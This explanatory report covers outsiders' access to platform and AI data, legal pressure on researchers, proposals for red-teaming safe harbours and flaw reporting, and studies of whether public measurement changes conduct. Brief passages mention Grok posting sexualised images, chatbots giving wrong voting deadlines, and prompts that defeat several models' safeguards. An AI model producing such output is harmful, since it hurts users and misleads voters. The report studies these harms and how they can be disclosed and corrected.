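In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. CCDH had published reports accusing X of failing to remove hateful posts. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms by copying posts automatically and had used another organisation's login to a data service. X also said the reports were misleading and relied on selected posts, but it did not sue for defamation, which would have required showing that they were false. It sought compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

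Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He reasoned that advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, not because it had copied posts. X appealed, and the case was still pending in December 2025. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit takes a small organisation money and time to defend, and researchers who followed this one had reason to hesitate before studying X.

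On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. They were CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor views they opposed.

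These people had also done work other than measurement. Breton had helped to create and enforce Europe's rules for platforms, Melford's organisation rated news sites so that advertisers could avoid some of them, and CCDH campaigned for platforms to remove particular users. People who disagree with that work can reasonably be more suspicious of the groups' numbers. But a travel ban does not test whether the numbers are right, which critics can do by asking for the data and repeating the count.

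Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident of the United States whose wife and child are citizens, also faced deportation. He sued the next day, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or removing him. The order did not cover the other four. The measures did not stop CCDH's work, and it published its Grok estimate four weeks later. They are probably a greater deterrent to a foreign doctoral student who needs a visa and has no organisation to pay for a lawyer.

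### A right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data that platforms would otherwise keep private. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It offers two kinds of access.

| | Internal data | Public data |
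|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Researchers at universities, nonprofits and similar bodies |
| What they can get | Records the company does not publish | Posts and other material anyone can see, in real time where possible |
| Who handles the request | A national regulator | The company |

In both cases researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. Their research must also address "systemic risks" in the EU, a category that includes many diffuse harms because it covers risks to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Researchers who receive internal data must publish their results free of charge.

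Access to internal data began only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A company cannot decide alone whether researchers get access, but it can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if handing them over would create a serious security problem or expose trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data. To protect privacy, the regulator can require researchers to work with sensitive records inside a secure system from which they cannot copy files.

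In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three kinds of breach, including obstructing researchers. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from copying public data independently. The fine came 18 days before the visa bans, and American officials condemned it as an attack on an American company.

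Whether Article 40 covers a chatbot depends on where people use it. It covers Grok's posts on X because X is a designated platform, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's sexualised images in January 2026. It also covers the AI Overviews in Google's search engine, which is designated too. A separate chatbot has no such duties until the Commission formally designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. But designating the search feature would not necessarily cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search.

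That distinction matters for emotional dependence, since people seldom use a search engine for company. Public data would not help either, because conversations with chatbots are private. But vetted researchers with access to OpenAI's internal data could check how the company arrived at its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users discuss suicide plans, and how often its software flagged someone wrongly. They could do this using test results and a sample of conversations with names removed, without publishing anyone's messages.

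### Safe harbours and a shared channel for flaws

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more limited remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith and follow reasonable rules on disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those testers' accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

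Deciding who is acting in good faith is difficult. If the company decides, it can admit friendly researchers and exclude critics. Programmes that offer selected researchers free access have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers beforehand, and that companies should give reasons for a suspension and allow appeals. But vetting takes time, and a citizens' group without a university's support might have trouble qualifying.

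A second paper by a similar team, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers how flaws are reported once someone finds them. Many flaws affect several companies' models, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A researcher may not know whom to tell, and some companies accept reports only about conventional security problems. The paper proposes a standard report form and a central organisation that would pass each report to every company affected. Unlike an incident database, this system would accept flaws that had not yet hurt anybody. For example, someone could report a chatbot that often gives the wrong voter registration deadline, even if no voter had yet missed the deadline as a result.

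Software security researchers usually give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That delay makes sense when criminals could exploit the flaw, but nobody can exploit an AI system's wrong answer about a voting deadline, and the election may be over before the 90 days end. A shared channel for reporting flaws would need shorter limits for such cases, or it would become another way to delay publication. It would also suit only flaws that others can reproduce from a written report, which excludes most slow harms to individual users.

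Companies can withdraw voluntary promises. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would have created a legal safe harbour for researchers and journalists who collected data from large platforms, including through volunteers' browser extensions, provided they took reasonable steps to protect users' privacy. Congress passed neither version. Under such a law, a platform that sued over an extension would have to challenge how the researchers had handled people's data, and could not win simply by citing its terms of service.

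## Studies of whether public measurement changes conduct

After outsiders measure a harm, somebody still has to act on the result. To show that their work matters, campaigners usually point to a company or government that changed course soon after they published a report. The report may have caused the change, but the timing is weak evidence, because the change might have happened anyway.

A policy that changes after public measurement may have changed for other reasons. The first CurieuzeNeuzen project, in Antwerp, published the final results of its volunteers' measurements in October 2016, and in 2017 the city introduced a zone that keeps out the most polluting vehicles. Van Brussel and Huyse report that the city had already planned the zone. It is also unclear how much public measurement contributed to Instacart's decision to end its price tests or to the 1963 nuclear test ban, since there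 were other pressures in both cases.

Failed campaigns also tend to go unreported. Suppose 100 groups each publish a report criticising a practice at a different company, and one company in ten would have dropped the practice within a few months for its own reasons. Even if the reports had no effect, ten groups would see a change follow their report. Those ten would give interviews and write case studies, while few of the other 90 would publicise that nothing had changed. Someone who collected the published accounts would conclude that reports nearly always work.

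Researchers can avoid both mistakes by deciding beforehand what they will compare. In a randomised field experiment, such as Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons, they compare the groups and report the difference even if it is zero. When they cannot randomise, they can at least follow a group that had less contact with the project.

### Measuring the air and driving less

The Belgian university KU Leuven took the second approach with the 2018 edition of CurieuzeNeuzen, which covered all of Flanders. Huyse, Bachus and colleagues ran seven surveys over 14 months and collected 55,386 completed questionnaires (*Samenvatting rapport*). Many people answered more than one survey.

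| Group | People | Completed surveys | Contact with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20,000 | 33,398 | Measured the air and received information |
| Applicants without tubes | 32,630 | 19,979 | Received information |
| Reference panel | 1,000 | 2,009 | Press and television only |

The organisers selected sites for the 20,000 places rather than drawing lots. Lazarus writes that they chose sites to give a fair spread of results, and The Brussels Times' *Citizen study on air quality in Flanders* reports that they included every Flemish municipality. This was sensible for a map, but it meant the evaluators had no randomised experiment. With more than two applicants for every place, the organisers could have chosen at random between neighbours, and later differences between the two groups would have shown the effect of taking part. As it was, the applicants without tubes lived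 in towns more often and drove less from the start.

| | Participants | Applicants without tubes | Reference panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they now drove less | About 50% | About 50% | 24% |
| Commuted by car every day, 2018 and 2019 | 40%, then 34% | 29%, then 23% | Too few answers |
| Drove every day for other trips, 2018 and 2019 | 20%, then 18.5% | 15%, then 12% | 28%, then 27% |

About half of the participants said the project had led them to drive less, and so did about half of the applicants who had measured nothing. The change was much smaller in their reports of how often they commuted by car, with the share who drove to work every day falling by six percentage points in both groups.

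Hanging up the tubes therefore seems to have had little additional effect. The information and press coverage may have led both groups to change their habits, or people who apply for such a project may already have been changing them. Only 174 members of the reference panel answered the question about commuting, too few to distinguish between these explanations. Many people also reported working from home more often, which would reduce commuting whatever they thought about air pollution.

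Huyse and colleagues suggest that their scale missed some real changes. Someone who cut their driving from three days a week to two would have ticked the same box both times. That may explain part of the gap between what people claimed and what they did, but people also like to give answers that reflect well on them. About half of the participants had planned to change something, and half of those did. Plans to travel more sustainably failed most often, mainly because people had no good alternative to the car.

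Participants' attitudes changed more than their habits, though some of the changes did not last. The share who were very worried about air pollution rose considerably after the results came out in 2018, then fell by about half of that increase by July 2019. In the reference panel, the share fell from 25% to 22%.

The surveys also asked about 18 possible policies. Support in the reference panel fell for 12 of them and rose slightly for one. Among participants and the other applicants, it held steady for eight, rose for six and fell for about four. Their support for banning gas and oil heating from 2050 rose from 36% to 46.7%. Flanders held elections in May 2019, and several parties campaigned against strict environmental rules. Huyse and colleagues think that taking part in research may have helped people to judge complicated measures for themselves. It is at least as likely that people who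 volunteer to measure pollution are harder to turn against environmental policy.

Self-interest also affected participants' views. Support for phasing out company cars rose from 62% to 66% after the results and then fell to 59%, as the views of people with and without company cars diverged.

The study's results call for caution, partly because KU Leuven's research institute was a partner in the project it evaluated. Response rates also fell, from up to 76% in the first survey to only about 45% in each of the next two, judging by the totals. The people who kept replying were probably the keenest, which would make the lasting effects look larger than they were.

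### What politicians did with the results

The KU Leuven team traced the political effects by searching municipal council minutes and counting questions in the Flemish parliament, according to EU-Citizen.Science, a European website on citizen science. Members of parliament asked 22 questions about CurieuzeNeuzen, in waves at its launch, when the results appeared, and a few weeks later. Dozens of municipalities took some action, such as discussing a polluted junction in council or drawing up changes to it. The Flemish air-quality plan for 2030 refers to the project, and Greenpeace used the results in a lawsuit against the government.

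Between 12% and 14% of participants and other applicants said they had approached an official or a local politician about the findings. If respondents were typical, that is roughly 7,000 people. This is probably an overestimate, since people who had done nothing had less reason to fill in the survey. These counts show that politicians heard about the problem, but asking a parliamentary question takes a politician almost no effort, and none of the counts shows that the air became cleaner.

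The smaller Antwerp project of 2016 shows more about how politicians use such findings. The parties that ran the city said the results confirmed the value of policies they had already announced, including the low-emission zone and investment in public transport. The opposition used the same results to demand lower speed limits on the ring road, more frequent public transport and a park-and-ride scheme. Antwerp's airport also handed out leaflets claiming the data showed that air traffic was not to blame, although the volunteers had set out to measure pollution from road traffic.

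The measurements gave every side new material for its arguments, but Van Brussel and Huyse do not show that any party reversed its position. The organisers did win over city officials, who at first doubted that the project would produce useful data. One way they did this was by showing officials the provisional results before publication, so that the city could prepare a reply. That probably made the results less embarrassing for the city, though some campaigners would have preferred the city to be embarrassed.

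Van Brussel and Huyse also found that the share of participants who wanted to take up advocacy rose from 8% before the results to 57% afterwards. They could not match each person's answers across the two surveys, and fewer than half as many people answered the second. Dropout alone cannot explain the increase, because even if everyone in the original 8% had answered again, they would have made up only about 17% of the second group. But these figures measure intentions, and people often don't act on them. In the 2018 project, 12–14% had approached a politician or official.

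### Public complaints about Chinese factories

The strongest evidence that public attention can change a company's behaviour comes from China, where the government measures hourly emissions at 24,620 large plants. Since 2013, official websites have published the readings alongside the legal limits. Yet about a third of the plants broke a limit at least once in 2019, so publishing accurate data had not been enough to make all of them comply.

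Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested what happens when citizens complain about specific violations. From May to December 2020, 12 graduate students checked all 12,596 apparent violations and confirmed 5,366. They checked because an instrument can give a false reading when a plant stops production. Volunteers then followed the instructions randomly assigned to each plant.

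The volunteers did nothing about one plant in seven. They complained privately about five in seven, either to the local environmental regulator or to the plant itself. They posted complaints about the rest on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, and tagged the regulator. The public and private complaints used almost the same words.

| | No complaint | Private complaint | Public complaint |
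|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a plant broke a limit on a given day | 0.94% | 0.71% | 0.36% |
| Days in violation per year at that rate | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Reduction | | 24% | 62% |

Public complaints also cut the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%, while private complaints had no clear effect. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken the rules in the weeks before the experiment, as one would expect, since the others had little to correct.

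The control group was essential because the 2,363 plants that broke a limit did so only two or three times each in eight months, on average. Most would have been within the limits a week after a complaint even if the complaint had no effect. Without a control group, a campaigner could have counted nearly every complaint as a success.

To find out why public complaints worked better, Buntaine and colleagues paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, chosen at random. The other posts averaged fewer than one. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the boosted posts and about 65% more likely to inspect the plant. Officials had said beforehand that part of their role was to prevent unrest over pollution, and that several directors of local environmental bureaus had lost their jobs after protests. The version published in the *American Economic Review*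 (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) concludes that public complaints seem to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

Regulators worked harder in response to likes that were fake. They would presumably respond the same way to a popular complaint that was wrong, although here the students had confirmed every violation first. Half of the public complaints carried bought likes, so ordinary posts might achieve less than the 62%.

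A regulator with few inspectors might also have neglected the plants that nobody complained about. To check for this, the researchers put 95% of plants at risk of a complaint in some cities and 70% in others. Plants in the control group did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5% lower there, although that estimate is only marginally statistically significant.

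The result may not fully carry over to other countries. Chinese officials answer to superiors who punish unrest, while a regulator in a democracy may ignore a post with ten likes. The plants could also comply unusually easily. Inspectors found that nearly all large polluters already owned the equipment to clean their emissions and sometimes switched it off to save energy. After public complaints, plants' emissions tended to fall below 40% of the legal limit rather than stay just under it, which is consistent with plants turning the equipment back on.

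### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Experiments in Uganda tested whether residents could improve a public service by monitoring it. In 2009 the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson published a trial in 50 rural health centres. Residents received information about their centre's performance and met to discuss it. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* reports that deaths among children under five fell by 33% and that infants gained weight. The trial suggested that citizen monitoring could save lives at low cost.

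About ten years later, a larger trial copied the programme as closely as possible and found much smaller effects. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) covered 187 health centres in 16 districts and followed 7,288 nearby households. In the treatment group, each community received a report card comparing its centre with the district average. Around 100 residents met to draw up a plan, the staff met separately, and the two groups then agreed on what each would do. Organisers returned every six months to check progress.

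Twenty months after the programme began, care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a patient from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. Treated centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of important medicines, and patients were 2.3 points more likely to say somebody had explained their diagnosis clearly. The trial found no effect on child deaths, other measures of health or how many people used the centres.

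Residents did not put more pressure on staff either, although the programme was based on the idea that they would. In treated areas, residents were less likely than those elsewhere to think the community would notice if health workers made no effort, and staff were less likely to think it would notice if a colleague failed to turn up.

There are several plausible reasons. Fewer than 20% of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings. Residents had no power to discipline a nurse, and they could not easily tell whether poor care came from laziness or from a lack of staff and supplies. Where government health officials attended the meetings, the effect on the quality of care nearly doubled. Officials have power over health workers, but they chose which meetings to attend and may have gone to places already likely to improve.

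Uganda's health services were also much worse at the time of the first trial, so there was more to gain from simple improvements. In the later trial, the programme reduced child deaths in the areas where they had been most common at the start. However, Raffler and colleagues compared many subgroups, and some will show an effect by chance. The first trial was also less precise, with 50 centres rather than 187, so chance may have made its result look larger than the true effect.

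### Forests and water in six countries

Running the same experiment in several places at once avoids depending on a single place. Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues reported such a project in 2021, with trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Each trial concerned a shared forest or water source that each user has a reason to overuse. The researchers randomly selected 400 communities to start monitoring the resource and compared them with 347 that did not.

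Most of the 400 communities monitored regularly for a year. On average they used somewhat less of the resource than the control communities, and people knew more about its condition and were more satisfied with how the community managed it. The effects were modest, but they show that monitoring can help even when a government or a nonprofit introduces it from outside, which some scholars had doubted.

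The individual trials suggest that it helps if the people who receive the measurements can act on them. In the Peruvian Amazon, Indigenous communities received satellite alerts about felled trees, along with training and pay for people who went to check. Forest loss fell in the first year, mostly in the communities under the greatest threat, and the effect weakened in the second. In China, volunteers monitored urban waterways and sent their results to officials, and pollution fell. The Amazon communities could confront whoever was cutting down the trees, and the Chinese officials could order a clean-up, whereas patients at a Ugandan clinic could neither confront those responsible nor order a remedy.

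### Named and unnamed companies

The best-known test of whether an audit changes AI products concerns older software, from 2017 and 2018. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were almost always right about light-skinned men and far less accurate for dark-skinned women.

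In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three programs. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors for dark-skinned women, 2017 | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
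| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved a great deal and did better than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. This is much better evidence than an anecdote about one company, because industry-wide progress should have helped Amazon and Kairos too.

The comparison still falls well short of an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their errors may also have fallen by half. The sample was only five companies, and the auditors did not choose the first three at random. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, so they could have improved on similar faces without improving as much on their customers' pictures. Amazon objected, correctly, that the auditors had tested a different feature from the face-matching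 it sold to the police, but this did not explain the errors.

Later repeat tests have mostly lacked even this comparison. The BBC found fewer significant problems in AI assistants' news answers in its second test, but it had named all four assistants in the first, so none could serve as a control.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to post the results of a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these results from 391 employers, and the students found them for 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it, and outsiders can't see what they use. Even with a publication requirement, then, researchers would have had very little data on whether the audits had made hiring fairer.

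### Which harms people say would move them

Organisers who rely on public pressure also have to choose a harm that people care about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four messages.

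Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about the risk of human extinction ranked last. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have ranked in the middle.

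Forcing people to choose is a good way to rank messages, because on an ordinary scale many people would rate every harm as very important. But a ranking doesn't measure how many people even the top message would persuade to act, such as by writing to Congress. The themes also left out most of the harms that are hardest to notice, including small overcharges and wrong answers about voting. Two of the three organisations behind the test try to influence public debate about AI, and the third runs campaigns for clients, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that work.

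Stated concern is a poor guide to political pressure. In focus groups, people worried a lot about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme in the survey may therefore produce few letters to politicians. A better test would send different messages to randomly chosen groups and count how many people in each signed a real petition. Measuring actions matters because self-reports may overstate change. Half of the Flemish drivers said they had cut back, but far fewer had stopped driving to work every day.

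### Why some measurements got a response

Naming a responsible company probably helps, but the Chinese experiment suggests that the audience matters more. Private complaints named the plant as clearly as public ones, and most went to the same regulators, but they achieved less than half as much. The public posts added the risk that other people would notice if the regulator did nothing.

Public measurement also seems more likely to change conduct when the remedy is easy. The Chinese plants had only to switch on equipment they owned, and the makers of face-analysis software could release a new version. Flemish commuters without a decent bus would have had to give up much more. No experiment has tested this directly by offering some companies an easier fix than others. Companies may also choose the easiest visible remedy over the one that helps the most people, for example by tuning a product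 to the auditor's photographs.

The evidence that an official must be able to act is only suggestive. It rests mainly on the contrast between China and Uganda, which differ in many other ways, and on the Ugandan meetings that officials chose to attend. For many harms from AI, no regulator has a clear duty to respond, and a complaint may reach only the company that caused the problem.

Repeated measurement may be the easiest condition for outsiders to provide. The effect of the Chinese complaints grew over the first months and then levelled off, as more plants learned that a violation would bring a complaint. Because the instruments ran continuously, volunteers could complain again whenever a plant broke the rules. Many audits of AI systems happen only once, so a company can fix what the auditors found and let the fault return in the next version without anyone noticing.
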